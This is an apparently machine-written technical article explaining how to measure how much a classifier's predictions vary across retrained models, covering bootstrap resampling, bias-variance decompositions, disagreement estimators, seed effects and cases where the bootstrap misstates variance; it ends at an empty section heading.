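# Measuring how much a classifier's predictions vary across retrained models: the bootstrap and the choice of variance definition

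## What it means for a prediction to vary across retrained models

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes by a rule learned from a sample of labelled examples. Training it the same way on a slightly different sample yields a slightly different rule, which puts some cases in a different class. Statisticians call this variance. Researchers measure it by training the classifier many times on resampled data and comparing the models' predictions for the same case. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) calls it "individual-level prediction instability", and researchers who combine models into ensembles call it diversity.

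Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, use two people from the COMPAS dataset to illustrate how predictions vary across retrained models. COMPAS covers 6,167 people, and researchers use it to train classifiers that predict who will reoffend within two years. The paper's example uses 100 logistic regressions (a standard model that weights each feature and turns the sum into a probability), each trained on a different resample of the training data. All 100 models predicted that the first person would reoffend, but they split evenly on the second. A court that picked one of these models at random would always get the same prediction for the first person, but would be equally likely to get either prediction for the second.

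According to the paper's appendix, the researchers chose these two people by searching the test set for the people with the most and the least consistent predictions. The appendix also describes 10 models and a five-five split, whereas the main text and the caption give 100 models. The difference matters because someone whom 70% of all possible models would label a reoffender still gets a five-five split from 10 models about one time in ten, so a search through more than a thousand people will easily turn up such cases. With 100 models, that person would almost never get an even split. Unstable predictions are still common in this dataset. When Cooper and colleagues trained 101 random forests (models that pool many decision trees) on it, nearly a quarter of the test set had predictions like the second person's.

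### A property of the learning process

Each of the 100 regressions is deterministic, so it gives the second person the same label every time it is run. The even split appears only across models. Cooper and colleagues therefore define variance for a learning process, meaning a fixed training procedure together with the random draw of its training data. Each training set that could be drawn leads to a model, and these models, each with its probability of arising, form a distribution. For a test example, which is a case held back from training, the fraction of retrained models that put it in class 1 is its vote share, written p. The first person in COMPAS has p = 1 and the second has p = 0.5. An analyst who has trained one model has drawn once from the distribution and cannot tell from the label alone whether a person is like the first or the second.

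Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992) made the same point about quality in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, the paper that brought this way of thinking into machine learning. The same training procedure can produce a model close to the best possible predictor from one training set and quite different models from others.

Most classifiers compute a score before they assign a label. A logistic regression, for example, estimates the probability of class 1, and a threshold turns that estimate into a label. A score near the threshold is some evidence that retraining could change the label, but the label's stability also depends on how much the score varies between models. With a threshold of 0.5, the label never changes if a hundred models all give a person 0.52, but it changes often if their scores are scattered between 0.2 and 0.9. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific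 machine learning* (2026) compares two ways of guessing which predictions will flip on retraining: the entropy of a single model's output, which is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over the classes, and disagreement with one extra model trained on resampled data. Disagreement did better on all eight chemistry datasets. The tenth of cases it ranked as riskiest contained 1 to 13 percentage points more of the flips than the tenth ranked riskiest by entropy.

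How much variance there is depends on what the analyst allows to change, so two variance figures are comparable only if the same things were free to vary in both. Cooper and colleagues fixed the models' configuration in advance and removed as many sources of randomness as they could, so that flips would trace back to the training data. Neural networks also vary because their training starts from random weights, and *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) notes that the same mathematics covers this source. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) separates the two sources for a simulated person whose true risk was 0.381, comparing 100 retrainings on resampled sets of 500 cases with retrainings on one fixed set where only the random seed changed. Across the simulation and a clinical dataset,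 predictions varied more for neural networks than for logistic regression, and under resampling the variation shrank as the training sets grew.

For large language models, "variance" can also refer to differences among one model's answers to the same question, which can occur without any retraining. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) compute bias and variance over repeated answers from one fixed model, usually at least 30 per question, and note that this departs from the classical meaning. Unlike the variance in the COMPAS example, theirs is a property of a single model.

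A vote share also doesn't show whether the votes are right. All the models predict that the first person will reoffend, so p is 1 whether or not that person does. Cooper and colleagues note that a learning process can be perfectly consistent and still wrong, because the measure of agreement doesn't use the true label.

Agreement between models is also different from calibration. A model is calibrated if, among the people it scores at 0.7, about 70% belong to class 1. Calibration therefore compares one model's scores with the labels, whereas variance compares models with each other. If one model uses only age and another uses only prior convictions, both may be well calibrated, yet the first may give a young person with no record 0.7 and the second 0.3. If a hundred models all give 0.9 to a group of whom 60% reoffend, the variance is zero but the calibration is poor.

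### Loss, noise and the two meanings of bias

Measuring how much harm the fluctuation does requires a loss function, which assigns an error value to each pair of label and prediction. Zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Cost-sensitive loss is C01 for a false positive (predicting 1 when the label is 0) and C10, which may differ from C01, for a false negative. Squared loss, the square of the difference between label and prediction, suits numerical predictions, such as scores.

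Once the loss is chosen, each case has a best possible prediction. That prediction can still be wrong because identical records can have different labels. For example, two people of the same age with the same history may go on to do different things. Let q be the probability that a case with given features belongs to class 1. Predicting 1 has an expected loss of (1 − q) × C01 and predicting 0 has an expected loss of q × C10, so the expected loss is lower for predicting 1 whenever q exceeds C01 / (C01 + C10). The Bayes-optimal classifier follows this rule for every case. Its threshold is 1/2 if both errors have the same loss, and 1/4 if a false negative has three times the loss of a false positive.

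Real models apply the same threshold to their estimated scores, so vote shares depend on the threshold as well as the scores. If a change in misclassification costs moves the threshold to 1/4, the people whose labels flip across retrained models are now those with scores near 1/4, even though no score has changed.

If the label is 1 with probability q = 0.7, even the Bayes-optimal classifier under zero-one loss, which predicts 1, is wrong 30% of the time. This error is called noise, and no training procedure can remove it. Bias, in the statistical sense, is the gap between what the learning process tends to predict and the best possible prediction. A straight-line model of a curved relationship is biased no matter how many times one retrains it. Noise and bias are hard to measure on real data because the Bayes-optimal classifier is unknown. Variance is easier to measure because it requires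 only the retrained models' predictions.

Statistical bias and discrimination are different things, but the word "bias" is used for both. Fairness researchers speak of "label bias" when the recorded labels reflect past discrimination. Cooper and colleagues point out that, in statistical terms, this counts as noise. A process with no statistical bias could still reproduce a discriminatory record faithfully, because statistical bias is measured against the recorded labels.

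### The squared-loss identity

For squared loss, noise, bias and variance add up exactly to the expected error. Fix one test example. Let Y be its label, with average q, and let f be the score that a randomly drawn model gives it, with average m over the distribution over models. Then split the error into three steps:

Y − f = (Y − q) + (q − m) + (m − f)

Squaring the right-hand side gives three squares and three cross terms. The cross terms vanish on average. Y − q averages to zero over the possible labels, m − f averages to zero over retrainings, q − m is a constant, and the label of a held-back case is independent of the training data. What remains is

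E[(Y − f)²] = E[(Y − q)²] + (q − m)² + E[(f − m)²]

or, in words, error = noise + squared bias + variance, where E stands for the average over labels and retrainings. Geman and colleagues derive it in much the same way.

Suppose a case has q = 0.7 and the learning process produces one of two equally likely models, which score the case 0.4 and 0.8. The average score m is 0.6. The noise is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, the squared bias is (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01, and the variance is 0.04, because each score lies 0.2 from the average. These add up to 0.26. Calculating the expected squared error directly gives the same result, since it is 0.30 for the model that scores 0.4 and 0.22 for the model that scores 0.8, and their average is 0.26.

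A predictor can have low variance and still be inaccurate. A nearest-neighbour predictor gives each case the average label of the k most similar training cases. If k is the size of the whole training set, every case gets the same average, which hardly changes from one large sample to the next. The variance is then close to zero, but the bias is large because the prediction doesn't depend on the case's features. With k = 1, the bias is small, but the variance is high because each prediction depends on the label of a single training case. Geman and colleagues use this example among others to show that procedures flexible enough to avoid bias tend to have high variance.

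The identity also shows how much error the variation adds, a use that James (2003) made explicit in *Variance and Bias for General Loss Functions*. If both models in the example had scored the case at their average, 0.6, the expected error would have been 0.22 instead of 0.26. The variation therefore added 0.04 to the error, which is exactly the variance. So under squared loss, the variance measures both how far the predictions move and how much error the movement adds. James remarks that people seldom notice this double role because it is so automatic.

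### Where zero-one loss departs from it

When the models output labels instead of scores, a single number can no longer measure both the spread of the predictions and the effect of that spread on error. Suppose a fifth of the retrained models put a case in class 1 and the rest put it in class 0, so that p = 0.2 and the usual prediction is 0. If the true label is 0, always predicting 0 would give an error rate of 0, and the variation raises it to 0.2. If the true label is 1, always predicting 0 would give an error rate of 1, and the variation lowers it to 0.8. Any measure of spread has the same value in both situations because the predictions are the same, but the effect on error is +0.2 in the first and −0.2 in the second.

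James uses "variance" for the spread of predictions across retrained models and "variance effect" for the change in error that this spread causes. In his example, an input has true probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for three classes. Two learning processes each choose the second class half the time, which is the wrong choice because the first is more likely. One process chooses the first class with probability 0.4 and the third with probability 0.1, and the other does the reverse. Both have a variance of 0.5 on James's definition, but compared with always choosing the second class, the spread lowers the first process's error by 0.01 and raises the second's by 0.11. Friedman had already observed in 1996 that more variance can mean less error. The two quantities were still related in practice, with a median correlation of 81% across James's six datasets, some simulated and some real.

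A different definition of variance will not restore the sum for zero-one loss. Wood and colleagues left open which losses split into noise, a bias, and a variance that does not depend on the labels. Heskes (2025) answered this for a broad class of losses in *Bias-variance decompositions*. Only Bregman divergences, and versions of them under a reversible change of variables, split this way. This family includes squared loss and the Kullback-Leibler divergence between probability distributions, but not zero-one loss.

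A definition of variance for labels therefore can't keep every property that variance has for scores, and researchers have chosen to keep different ones. According to James, Tibshirani's 1996 definition keeps the spread of the votes. Dietterich and Kong's 1995 definition is based on the change in error and can be negative.

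## Retraining on bootstrap samples, step by step

Ideally, each model would be retrained on a fresh sample from the population, but usually only one dataset is available. The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, treats that dataset as a stand-in for the population and draws new training sets from it.

A bootstrap replicate of n training rows is a sample of n rows drawn from them at random with replacement, so some rows appear two or three times and others not at all. The probability that a given row is never drawn is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is about 0.37 unless n is very small, so a replicate contains about 63% of the original rows.

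1. Split the data at random into training rows and test rows, and put the test rows away.
2. Draw B replicates from the training rows, each as large as the training set.
3. Train one model on each replicate, keeping the training procedure and its settings the same.
4. Apply every model to every test case and store the results in a table with a row for each test case and a column for each model. If the models compute scores, store those too, so that a change of threshold later needs no retraining.
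5. Compute the vote share for each row of the table, and from it the chosen measure of variance.
6. Repeat all of this with several other random splits, to see how much the results depend on which cases landed in the test set.

### Why the test set comes out first

If an analyst skips the first step and draws the replicates from the whole dataset, about 63% of the models will have trained on any given case. A nearest-neighbour predictor with k = 1 always predicts the recorded label for a case in its training data. If the other 37% of the models split evenly, the share that agrees with the recorded label is 0.63 + 0.37 × 0.5, or about 0.82. Pairwise disagreement is then 0.30, instead of the 0.50 found among models that didn't train on the case, so the case looks more stable than it is. The distortion is much smaller for a logistic regression with a handful of features, since one row among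 thousands barely changes the fit.

Testing each model only on the rows its replicate left out avoids this leak without reserving a test set. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) did this for five deep-learning tasks in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Every row then serves as a test case at some point, but with 100 replicates each row gets predictions from only about 37 models, and those models differ from row to row. The method therefore suits estimating average error better than studying individual cases.

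### Three published designs

Domingos (2000), in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*, used a simple version of the procedure on 30 public datasets. He drew 100 bootstrap replicates from a randomly chosen two-thirds of each dataset and used the remaining third as the test set. He assumed zero noise, which affects the bias estimates but not the variance.

Cooper and colleagues drew 101 replicates for each of 10 train/test splits, or 1,010 models for each combination of dataset and classifier type. Using an odd number of replicates per split rules out ties between two classes. They fixed the hyperparameters (settings that training does not adjust, such as the depth of a tree) after an initial search, so their variance figures exclude any instability the search would have added.

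Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, ask how different a model's risk estimates might have been if it had been developed on other patients. The analyst first uses the finished model to calculate an original risk estimate for everyone in the development dataset. The analyst then draws a bootstrap sample of the same size, repeats the entire model-building strategy on it, including any variable selection and tuning, and applies the resulting model to everyone in the development dataset. Riley and Collins recommend repeating the bootstrap steps at least 200 times and use 1,000 repetitions in their examples.

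Three summaries compare the bootstrap models' predictions with the original model's. The mean absolute prediction error (MAPE) is the average absolute difference between a person's bootstrap estimates and their original estimate. The classification instability index is the fraction of bootstrap models that put the person on the opposite side of the decision threshold from the original model. A prediction instability plot shows everyone's bootstrap estimates against their original estimates, often with the range that holds the middle 95% of the bootstrap estimates.

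Riley and Collins tried the procedure on GUSTO-I, a dataset of heart-attack patients, using models that predict death within 30 days. A logistic regression had an average MAPE of 0.0027 when built on all 40,830 patients and 0.03 when built on 300. With 300 patients, bootstrap estimates for a patient whose original estimated risk was 0.5 ranged from 0.1 to 0.8. Riley and Collins therefore insist that replicates match the size of the original dataset. Repeating every step matters too. A random forest of shallow trees built on 752 patients had an average MAPE of 0.019. The average rose to 0.045 when the strategy also held back 300 of those patients at random to recalibrate the forest and the bootstrap repeated that random split. Most of the rise came from having fewer patients to build the forest on, but a bootstrap that started after the split would not have measured the part caused by the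 split itself.

The procedure reserves no test set, so every patient can be used to build the model, which is an advantage in small clinical studies. But about 63% of the bootstrap models have trained on any given patient. For the reason given above, a flexible model's predictions may vary less for these patients than for new ones.

Clinical researchers now routinely report the results of this procedure when they validate a model. *Incidence and risk factors of perioperative respiratory adverse events*, a study of children undergoing surgery in Brazil, reports an average MAPE of 0.0006 over 1,000 bootstrap samples. *Predicting 7‐year‐olds mental health in the perinatal period* gives a 95% range of 0.10 to 0.30 for a child with an original risk of 0.2. That whole range is above the study's high-risk threshold of 0.08, so retraining changes such a child's score considerably but rarely changes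 the label.

### What cross-validation estimates instead

Many researchers use cross-validation when they want to retrain a model several times. In the five-fold version, the analyst divides the data into five parts, trains a model on four and tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test set. The share of wrong predictions across all cases estimates the error rate of the training procedure. But each case gets a prediction from only one model, so the analyst can't tell whether another model would have given a particular person a different label.

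Applying all five fold models to a common test set would give only five predictions per case, which is weak evidence of how much the prediction for that case varies. If 30% of all possible models disagree with the majority prediction, five independent models will still all agree about one time in six. The fold models are even more likely to agree, because any two of them share three-quarters of their training rows.

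Cooper and colleagues argue that the problem affects published fairness results, since most fairness research evaluates individual models chosen by cross-validation with a handful of random seeds. On COMPAS and a German credit dataset, the individual models they trained had very different error rates for the same demographic group, so a study's finding could depend on which model the researchers happened to pick.

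### How many models are enough

Given the dataset, each model's vote on a case is like an independent toss of a coin that lands on class 1 with probability p. The standard error of the estimated vote share is therefore

√(p(1 − p)/B)

The standard error of the vote share is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.10 for 25 models, 0.05 for 100 and 0.016 for 1,000. An evenly split case can easily have a vote share of 0.3 or 0.7 with 25 models, but with 1,000 its share will nearly always fall between 0.47 and 0.53. This Monte Carlo error comes from training B models instead of all the possible ones. Training more models reduces it but doesn't help if the replicates imitate fresh samples poorly.

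The number of models needed depends on what the analyst will report. An average over the test set needs fewer models than a statement about one person, because errors on different cases partly cancel, although an unusual replicate can shift many predictions at once. Estimating the end points of a 95% range takes more models, because only two or three out of 100 lie beyond each end, compared with 25 out of 1,000.

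Efron and Tibshirani's textbook recommends 50 to 200 replicates, advice that Cooper and colleagues cite. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* uses 100 bootstrap models at a time from a pool of 200. It cites Riley and Collins as recommending at least 100, but Riley and Collins's paper gives the minimum as 200.

The number of retrained models needed to estimate disagreement grows only with the logarithm of the number of test examples. Kulynych, Hsu and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training*. They kept the data fixed and varied only the random noise that private training adds to protect the people in the dataset, but the same reasoning applies to bootstrap votes. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, B = ln(2k/δ)/(2ε²) models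 are enough to bring the vote shares of all k examples within ε of their true values simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − δ. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% probability, 185 models are enough for one example, 530 for a thousand and 876 for a million. These are worst-case figures, and fewer models will often be enough.

Kulynych and colleagues define disagreement as 4p(1 − p), so an even split scores 1. Pairwise disagreement is 0.5 for an even split, so halving their figures makes the two measures comparable.

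### Estimating disagreement without bias

Suppose 71 of 101 models put a case in class 1 and 30 put it in class 0. There are 101 × 100 = 10,100 ways to pick one model and then a different one, and in 2 × 71 × 30 = 4,260 of them the two models disagree. The estimated pairwise disagreement is 4,260/10,100, or 0.42. In general, with B₁ votes for class 1 and B₀ for class 0, the estimate is

2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

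Cooper and colleagues estimate self-consistency as one minus the fraction of pairs of retrained models that disagree on an example. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* calls the same fraction the "decision flip rate".

The estimate is unbiased because any two independently trained models disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and averaging over pairs doesn't change the expected value, even when the pairs overlap. Putting the estimated vote share into 2p(1 − p) is equivalent to dividing by B² instead, which also counts each model's pairing with itself. Those pairs never disagree, so the expected result is (B − 1)/B times the true value, which is 20% too low with five models and about 1% too low with 101.

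The unbiased estimate of pairwise disagreement can slightly exceed 0.5, the largest possible true value. If 100 models split 50–50, for example, the estimate is 0.505. When the true value is 0.5, uneven splits give estimates below 0.5, so near-even splits must give estimates slightly above it for the average to be correct. Domingos mentions a similar effect in an earlier method by Kohavi and Wolpert, where correcting the estimate of statistical bias can make that estimate negative.

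Main-prediction variance is harder to estimate. For two classes under zero-one loss, the obvious estimate is the minority class's share of the votes. This is too low on average, because the same votes determine which class counts as the minority. If the true p is 0.5, for example, five votes split 3 to 2 in either direction give an estimate of 0.4, and no other split gives more. The table gives the expected values for p = 0.5, where the true pairwise disagreement and main-prediction variance are both 0.5.

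| Models (B) | Standard error of vote share | Pairwise estimate, dividing by B(B − 1) | Pairwise estimate, dividing by B² | Main-prediction variance, using the sample majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.224 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.313 |
| 25 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.480 | 0.419 |
| 101 | 0.050 | 0.500 | 0.495 | 0.460 |
| 1,001 | 0.016 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.487 |

The bias shrinks quickly as predictions move away from an even split. At p = 0.7, five models give 0.25 on average instead of 0.30, and with 25 models the shortfall nearly disappears. The bias therefore mainly affects the least stable cases. Two studies that train different numbers of models can also report different main-prediction variances for the same learning process.

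To check whether this matters, the analyst can find the majority with half of the models and measure dissent among the other half. If the first half picks the wrong majority, the measured dissent is too high, so this estimate is too high on average. The true value lies between the expected values of the two estimates. If the two estimates are close, the analyst can ignore the bias.

### Fixing, varying or crossing the random seeds

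A seed determines the random choices in a training procedure, such as a neural network's starting weights and the order in which it processes the training rows. If the analyst uses the same seed throughout, the models differ because of their data, but the result holds only for that seed. If every replicate gets a new seed, the votes reflect the total variation from collecting new data and training from scratch. This requires no extra computation and is the better default when only the total matters. Bouthillier and colleagues likewise recommend randomising as many sources of variation as possible when comparing algorithms.

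Splitting the total variance into parts due to data and seeds takes more care. Bouthillier and colleagues varied each source 200 times while holding the others fixed, and they warn that the separate variances don't simply add up to the total. The seed may matter more with some training sets than with others, and an experiment with one fixed training set can't detect this. The separate data and seed experiments in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* have the same limitation.

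A crossed design solves this by training R models with different seeds on each of K replicates. Let S be the score that a model gives to one test case and D the replicate it was trained on. The law of total variance states that

Var(S) = Var(E[S | D]) + E[Var(S | D)]

The first term on the right is the data component, the variance between replicates after averaging over all possible seeds. The second is the seed component, the variance between seeds within a replicate, averaged over replicates.

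Suppose the analyst trains R = 4 models with different seeds on each of K = 50 bootstrap replicates, which makes 200 models. For each replicate the analyst averages the four scores, and these 50 averages have a variance of 0.0060. The variance among the four scores within a replicate is 0.0040 on average. The 0.0060 overstates the data component because an average of only four seeds still contains some seed variation, 0.0040/4 = 0.0010. The data component is therefore 0.0060 − 0.0010 = 0.0050, and the total variance is 0.0050 + 0.0040 = 0.0090. With few replicates the subtraction can give a negative number, which means the data component is too small to distinguish from zero.

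The subtraction assumes that each replicate gets fresh seeds. If the analyst reuses the same four seeds for every replicate, any shift that a seed causes in every replicate affects all 50 averages equally and adds nothing to the variance between them. Subtracting the full 0.0010 would then remove too much, and a two-way analysis of variance is appropriate instead.

Getting this extra information makes the estimate of the average score less precise. The 200 models share 50 training sets, so the standard error is 0.011, compared with 0.007 for 200 independent models.

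The same method works for predicted labels. Two models trained on the same replicate with different seeds disagree only because of the seed. If they are also trained on different replicates, the data can make them disagree too, so comparing the two disagreement rates shows how much disagreement the data add.

Retraining with the same seed doesn't always produce the same model. *LODESTAR* (2026), which trains a system for choosing among a language model's answers, reports that a repeat run with the same seed moved the average score by 0.0010. The repeat run differed in execution details, such as the order in which the hardware added numbers. Across three seeds that changed the grouping and order of the training questions, the standard deviation was 0.0054. Before attributing small differences to the data, an analyst should therefore run at least one exact repeat to measure the variation that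 remains when the data and seed are fixed.

### When full retraining is too expensive

Computing time is rarely an obstacle for small tabular datasets. Cooper and colleagues trained several million models in about 10 hours of computing. The experiments of Bouthillier and colleagues, on deep networks of modest size, took about eight GPU-years. Repeating the hyperparameter search for every model uses the most compute in a complete design. For estimating average performance, Bouthillier and colleagues found that tuning once and randomising the other sources of variation was a good substitute, using about one fifty-first of the compute.

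An analyst who can train only a few models can still estimate average pairwise disagreement. The share of test cases on which two independently trained models disagree is an unbiased estimate of it, although two votes provide almost no information about any one case. Three or four models are much better than two, because with a single pair the analyst cannot judge how reliable the estimate is. Main-prediction variance is a poor choice here because its downward bias is worst when there are few votes.

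Training on smaller subsamples also takes less compute, but it measures how much predictions vary when the training set is smaller. Predictions usually vary more with fewer training rows, as the GUSTO-I results show, so the estimate will tend to overstate the variance of training on the full dataset. Subsampling makes more sense when the smaller size is itself of interest. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, for example, draws training sets of 500 or 5,000 patients without replacement from the much larger GUSTO-I dataset.

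With large language models, researchers usually repeat only the fine-tuning, the final training that adapts an existing model to a task and takes comparatively little compute. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that even this takes enough compute to make comparisons across seeds rare, and uses three seeds. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) uses five. For one small Llama model, changing only the seed could move the harmfulness score from 0.73 to 0.82. *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026) reports single runs for its main experiment because there are so many combinations of model and task, and adds three runs each for a few representative combinations. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats fine-tuning with three or four seeds, and in one comparison repeats only the last stage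 from a shared checkpoint, which takes even less compute.

These experiments vary the seeds but not the set of training examples, so they measure only part of the variance that a bootstrap would. They also leave out any variation from pretraining, the initial training that produces the base model, and that variation could be substantial. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that language models trained with different seeds gave to the next word or word fragment. The models' predictions diverged during part of training, and those of the smaller models never fully converged again.

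Three runs are also very few. If 30% of possible models predict a different class from the rest on a case, three independent models will all agree more than a third of the time. Even the standard deviation of an overall score is imprecise with three runs. If scores are normally distributed, its 95% confidence interval runs from about half the observed value to six times it.

Retrained models can have similar overall accuracies but make different predictions on individual cases. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, a baseline method had accuracies of 0.522, 0.522 and 0.520 with three seeds. Two models with an accuracy of 0.522 might make exactly the same mistakes, or one might be right on nearly every question that the other gets wrong. Distinguishing these possibilities requires each model's individual predictions, and saving them takes almost no extra effort once the models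 have run.

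## When the bootstrap misstates the variance

A bootstrap estimate can be wrong no matter how many models are trained, because all the replicates come from one dataset, whereas the true variance is across models trained on fresh samples from the population. The estimate can be too low or too high. For one simple classifier, it is about half of the true disagreement between models, and for a linear regression with many features, it can be three times the true variance.

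### The sample in place of the population

Efron and Tibshirani, in *An Introduction to the Bootstrap*, call the use of the dataset in place of the population the plug-in principle.

Efron's *Bootstrap Methods* (1979) begins with the mean of a column of zeros and ones, a case where the substitution works. If a share θ of the population are ones, the mean of a fresh sample of n rows has variance θ(1 − θ)/n. The mean of a bootstrap replicate has variance x̄(1 − x̄)/n, where x̄ is the share of ones in the dataset. With 1,000 rows, of which 30% are ones, the bootstrap standard error is 0.0145. If the true share is 32%, the correct value is 0.0148, so an error of two percentage points in the share barely changes the standard error.

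Even when the bootstrap works, the dataset limits the accuracy of its estimate. Efron used it to estimate the expected error of the sample median from samples of 13 rows. The true expected error was 0.95, and the estimates averaged 1.00 over 200 samples, with a standard deviation of 0.32. He calculated that using infinitely many replicates per sample, instead of 100, would have lowered the standard deviation only to 0.31, so nearly all the error came from which 13 rows were in the sample.

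For a retrained classifier, substituting the dataset for the population requires independent rows, because the bootstrap draws each row separately, and a representative dataset, because every replicate inherits its composition. The learner's output must also be smooth, meaning that adding or removing a few rows changes the scores only slightly. The mean is as smooth as possible, since each row contributes 1/n of it.

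Even when all of this holds, the estimate for a single case is rough. Suppose a case's scores across models retrained on fresh samples are normally distributed and centred on the threshold. The true vote share is then 0.5, and two models disagree half the time. The bootstrap scores have the right spread, but they centre on the score that this dataset produces. If that score is one standard deviation above the threshold, 84% of the bootstrap models predict class 1. Over all possible datasets, the bootstrap vote share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the estimated disagreement averages 1/3 instead of 1/2. The estimate is too high on average for a case whose mean score is two standard deviations from the threshold, where the true disagreement is 0.04 and the bootstrap gives 0.11.

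These errors cancel in an average over the test set if the cases' scores are spread evenly around the threshold, but they remain in the estimate for any one person, however many models the analyst trains.

### Missing and repeated rows

A large bootstrap replicate contains about 1 − 1/e, or 63.2%, of the dataset's rows. A second replicate contains any given row with the same probability, independently of the first, so the two share about 0.632², or 40%, of the dataset's rows. Two fresh samples from a large population would share almost none.

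Each bootstrap sample contains fewer distinct rows than the original data, and a model trained on fewer distinct rows usually varies more, which raises the variance estimate. Bootstrap samples also share many of their rows, so the models resemble each other more than models trained on separate samples, which lowers the estimate. The two effects balance almost exactly for a mean, but either can be larger for other learners.

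Repeated rows can also make the bootstrap misstate the variance. About 18% of the dataset's rows appear twice in a replicate, and another 8% appear three times or more. Logistic regression treats a row that appears twice as two people with identical records. The copies don't affect the predictions of a nearest-neighbour predictor with k = 1, so for that predictor a replicate is equivalent to a smaller sample.

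The copies do more damage if the training procedure holds back some rows to choose settings or decide when to stop training. If it holds back a random fifth of the replicate, a held-back row has a 1 − e^(−0.8), or 55%, chance of having a copy in the other four-fifths. The procedure then tests its candidate settings largely on rows it has already trained on, so it will favour settings that memorise the data. The analyst can prevent this by keeping all copies of a row on the same side of the split.

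### Where the bootstrap finds half the disagreement

Suppose a nearest-neighbour predictor with k = 1 has a training set so large that a case's closest neighbours all closely resemble it, and each of these neighbours has label 1 with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Two models trained on fresh samples copy their labels for the case from different rows, so they disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

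Now rank the rows of one dataset by their distance from the case. Each bootstrap model copies the label of the closest row that its replicate contains. Let q = 1/e be the probability that a replicate misses a given row. A model uses the row with rank j if its replicate misses the j − 1 closer rows and contains that one, which happens with probability qʲ⁻¹(1 − q). The probability that two models use the same row is the sum of the squares of these probabilities over all ranks:

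(1 − q)²(1 + q² + q⁴ + …) = (1 − q)² / (1 − q²) = (1 − q) / (1 + q) = 0.462

Two models that use the same row always agree. In the other 53.8% of cases, they copy labels from different rows and disagree with probability 0.18. The expected disagreement is therefore 0.538 × 0.18 = 0.097, about 54% of the true value of 0.18.

The size of the dataset doesn't appear in this result, so collecting more data won't fix the error. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* justifies its use of the bootstrap by noting that the dataset's distribution converges to the population's as the number of rows grows. That is true here as well, but it isn't enough to make the bootstrap variance correct, because the prediction depends on a single row.

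The value 0.097 is also an average over possible datasets, and the bootstrap may give a very different value on any one of them. In 59% of datasets, the five closest rows all have label 1, and the bootstrap gives a disagreement below 0.014. If the closest row has label 0 and the next several have label 1, the bootstrap gives about 0.47.

A predictor that averages the labels of 100 neighbours from a much larger dataset behaves more like the mean, and the bootstrap estimates the variance of its score well. Fully grown decision trees, and neural networks that fit every training label exactly, can depend heavily on single rows. The bootstrap may understate their variance too, but the 54% figure applies only to this example.

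### Too many features for the number of rows

El Karoui and Purdom (2016), in *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?*, found that the bootstrap can instead overstate the variance in linear regression. They simulated datasets of 500 independent rows with well-behaved features, fitted a regression to each, and compared the bootstrap variance of one coefficient with its true variance. With 0.3 features per row, the bootstrap variance was about 1.3 times the true value for ordinary least squares and about twice the true value for two alternatives that limit the influence of outliers. With 0.5 features per row, their theory predicts a factor of about 3 for least squares, and the bootstrap confidence intervals in their simulations were 80% too wide.

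The missing rows explain much of this. With 500 rows and 150 features, a replicate has only about 316 distinct rows to estimate 150 coefficients. Least-squares coefficients fitted to fresh samples of 316 rows would have about twice the variance of those fitted to 500. The overlap between replicates offsets only part of the excess. With more than 0.63 features per row, a large replicate will almost always have fewer distinct rows than features, so least squares no longer has a unique solution.

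Most classifiers with many features use a penalty that keeps the coefficients small. In *Analysis of Bootstrap and Subsampling in High-dimensional Regularized Regression*, Clarté, Vandenbroucque and colleagues (2024) calculated how accurately the bootstrap estimates variance for linear and logistic regression with such a penalty. When the penalty was weak, the bootstrap overstated the variance of the coefficients if there were more rows than features and understated it if there were more features than rows. A stronger penalty reduced the error. The reversal makes sense because the coefficients of such a model are a weighted sum of its training rows. When there are more features than rows, every bootstrap model is limited to combinations of the original rows, whereas a fresh sample would allow different ones.

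Both papers study coefficients rather than labels, but the coefficients determine the scores. If the bootstrap overestimates the spread of a case's scores, it will usually also overestimate how often the case's label flips.

For linear regression, Clarté and colleagues show that the relative error of the bootstrap variance eventually shrinks with the square of the number of rows per feature, so the error is small with several thousand rows and a few dozen features. However, seven of the nine chemistry datasets in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* have more features than training rows, and the most extreme has 304 rows and 2,048 features. Pairs of bootstrap models gave different labels to between 8.0% and 21.8% of the test cases, depending on the dataset. The paper states that these figures describe bootstrap samples, which stand in for fresh ones. Its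 models are small neural networks, so the results for linear models don't show whether the rates for fresh samples are higher or lower.

### Neural networks

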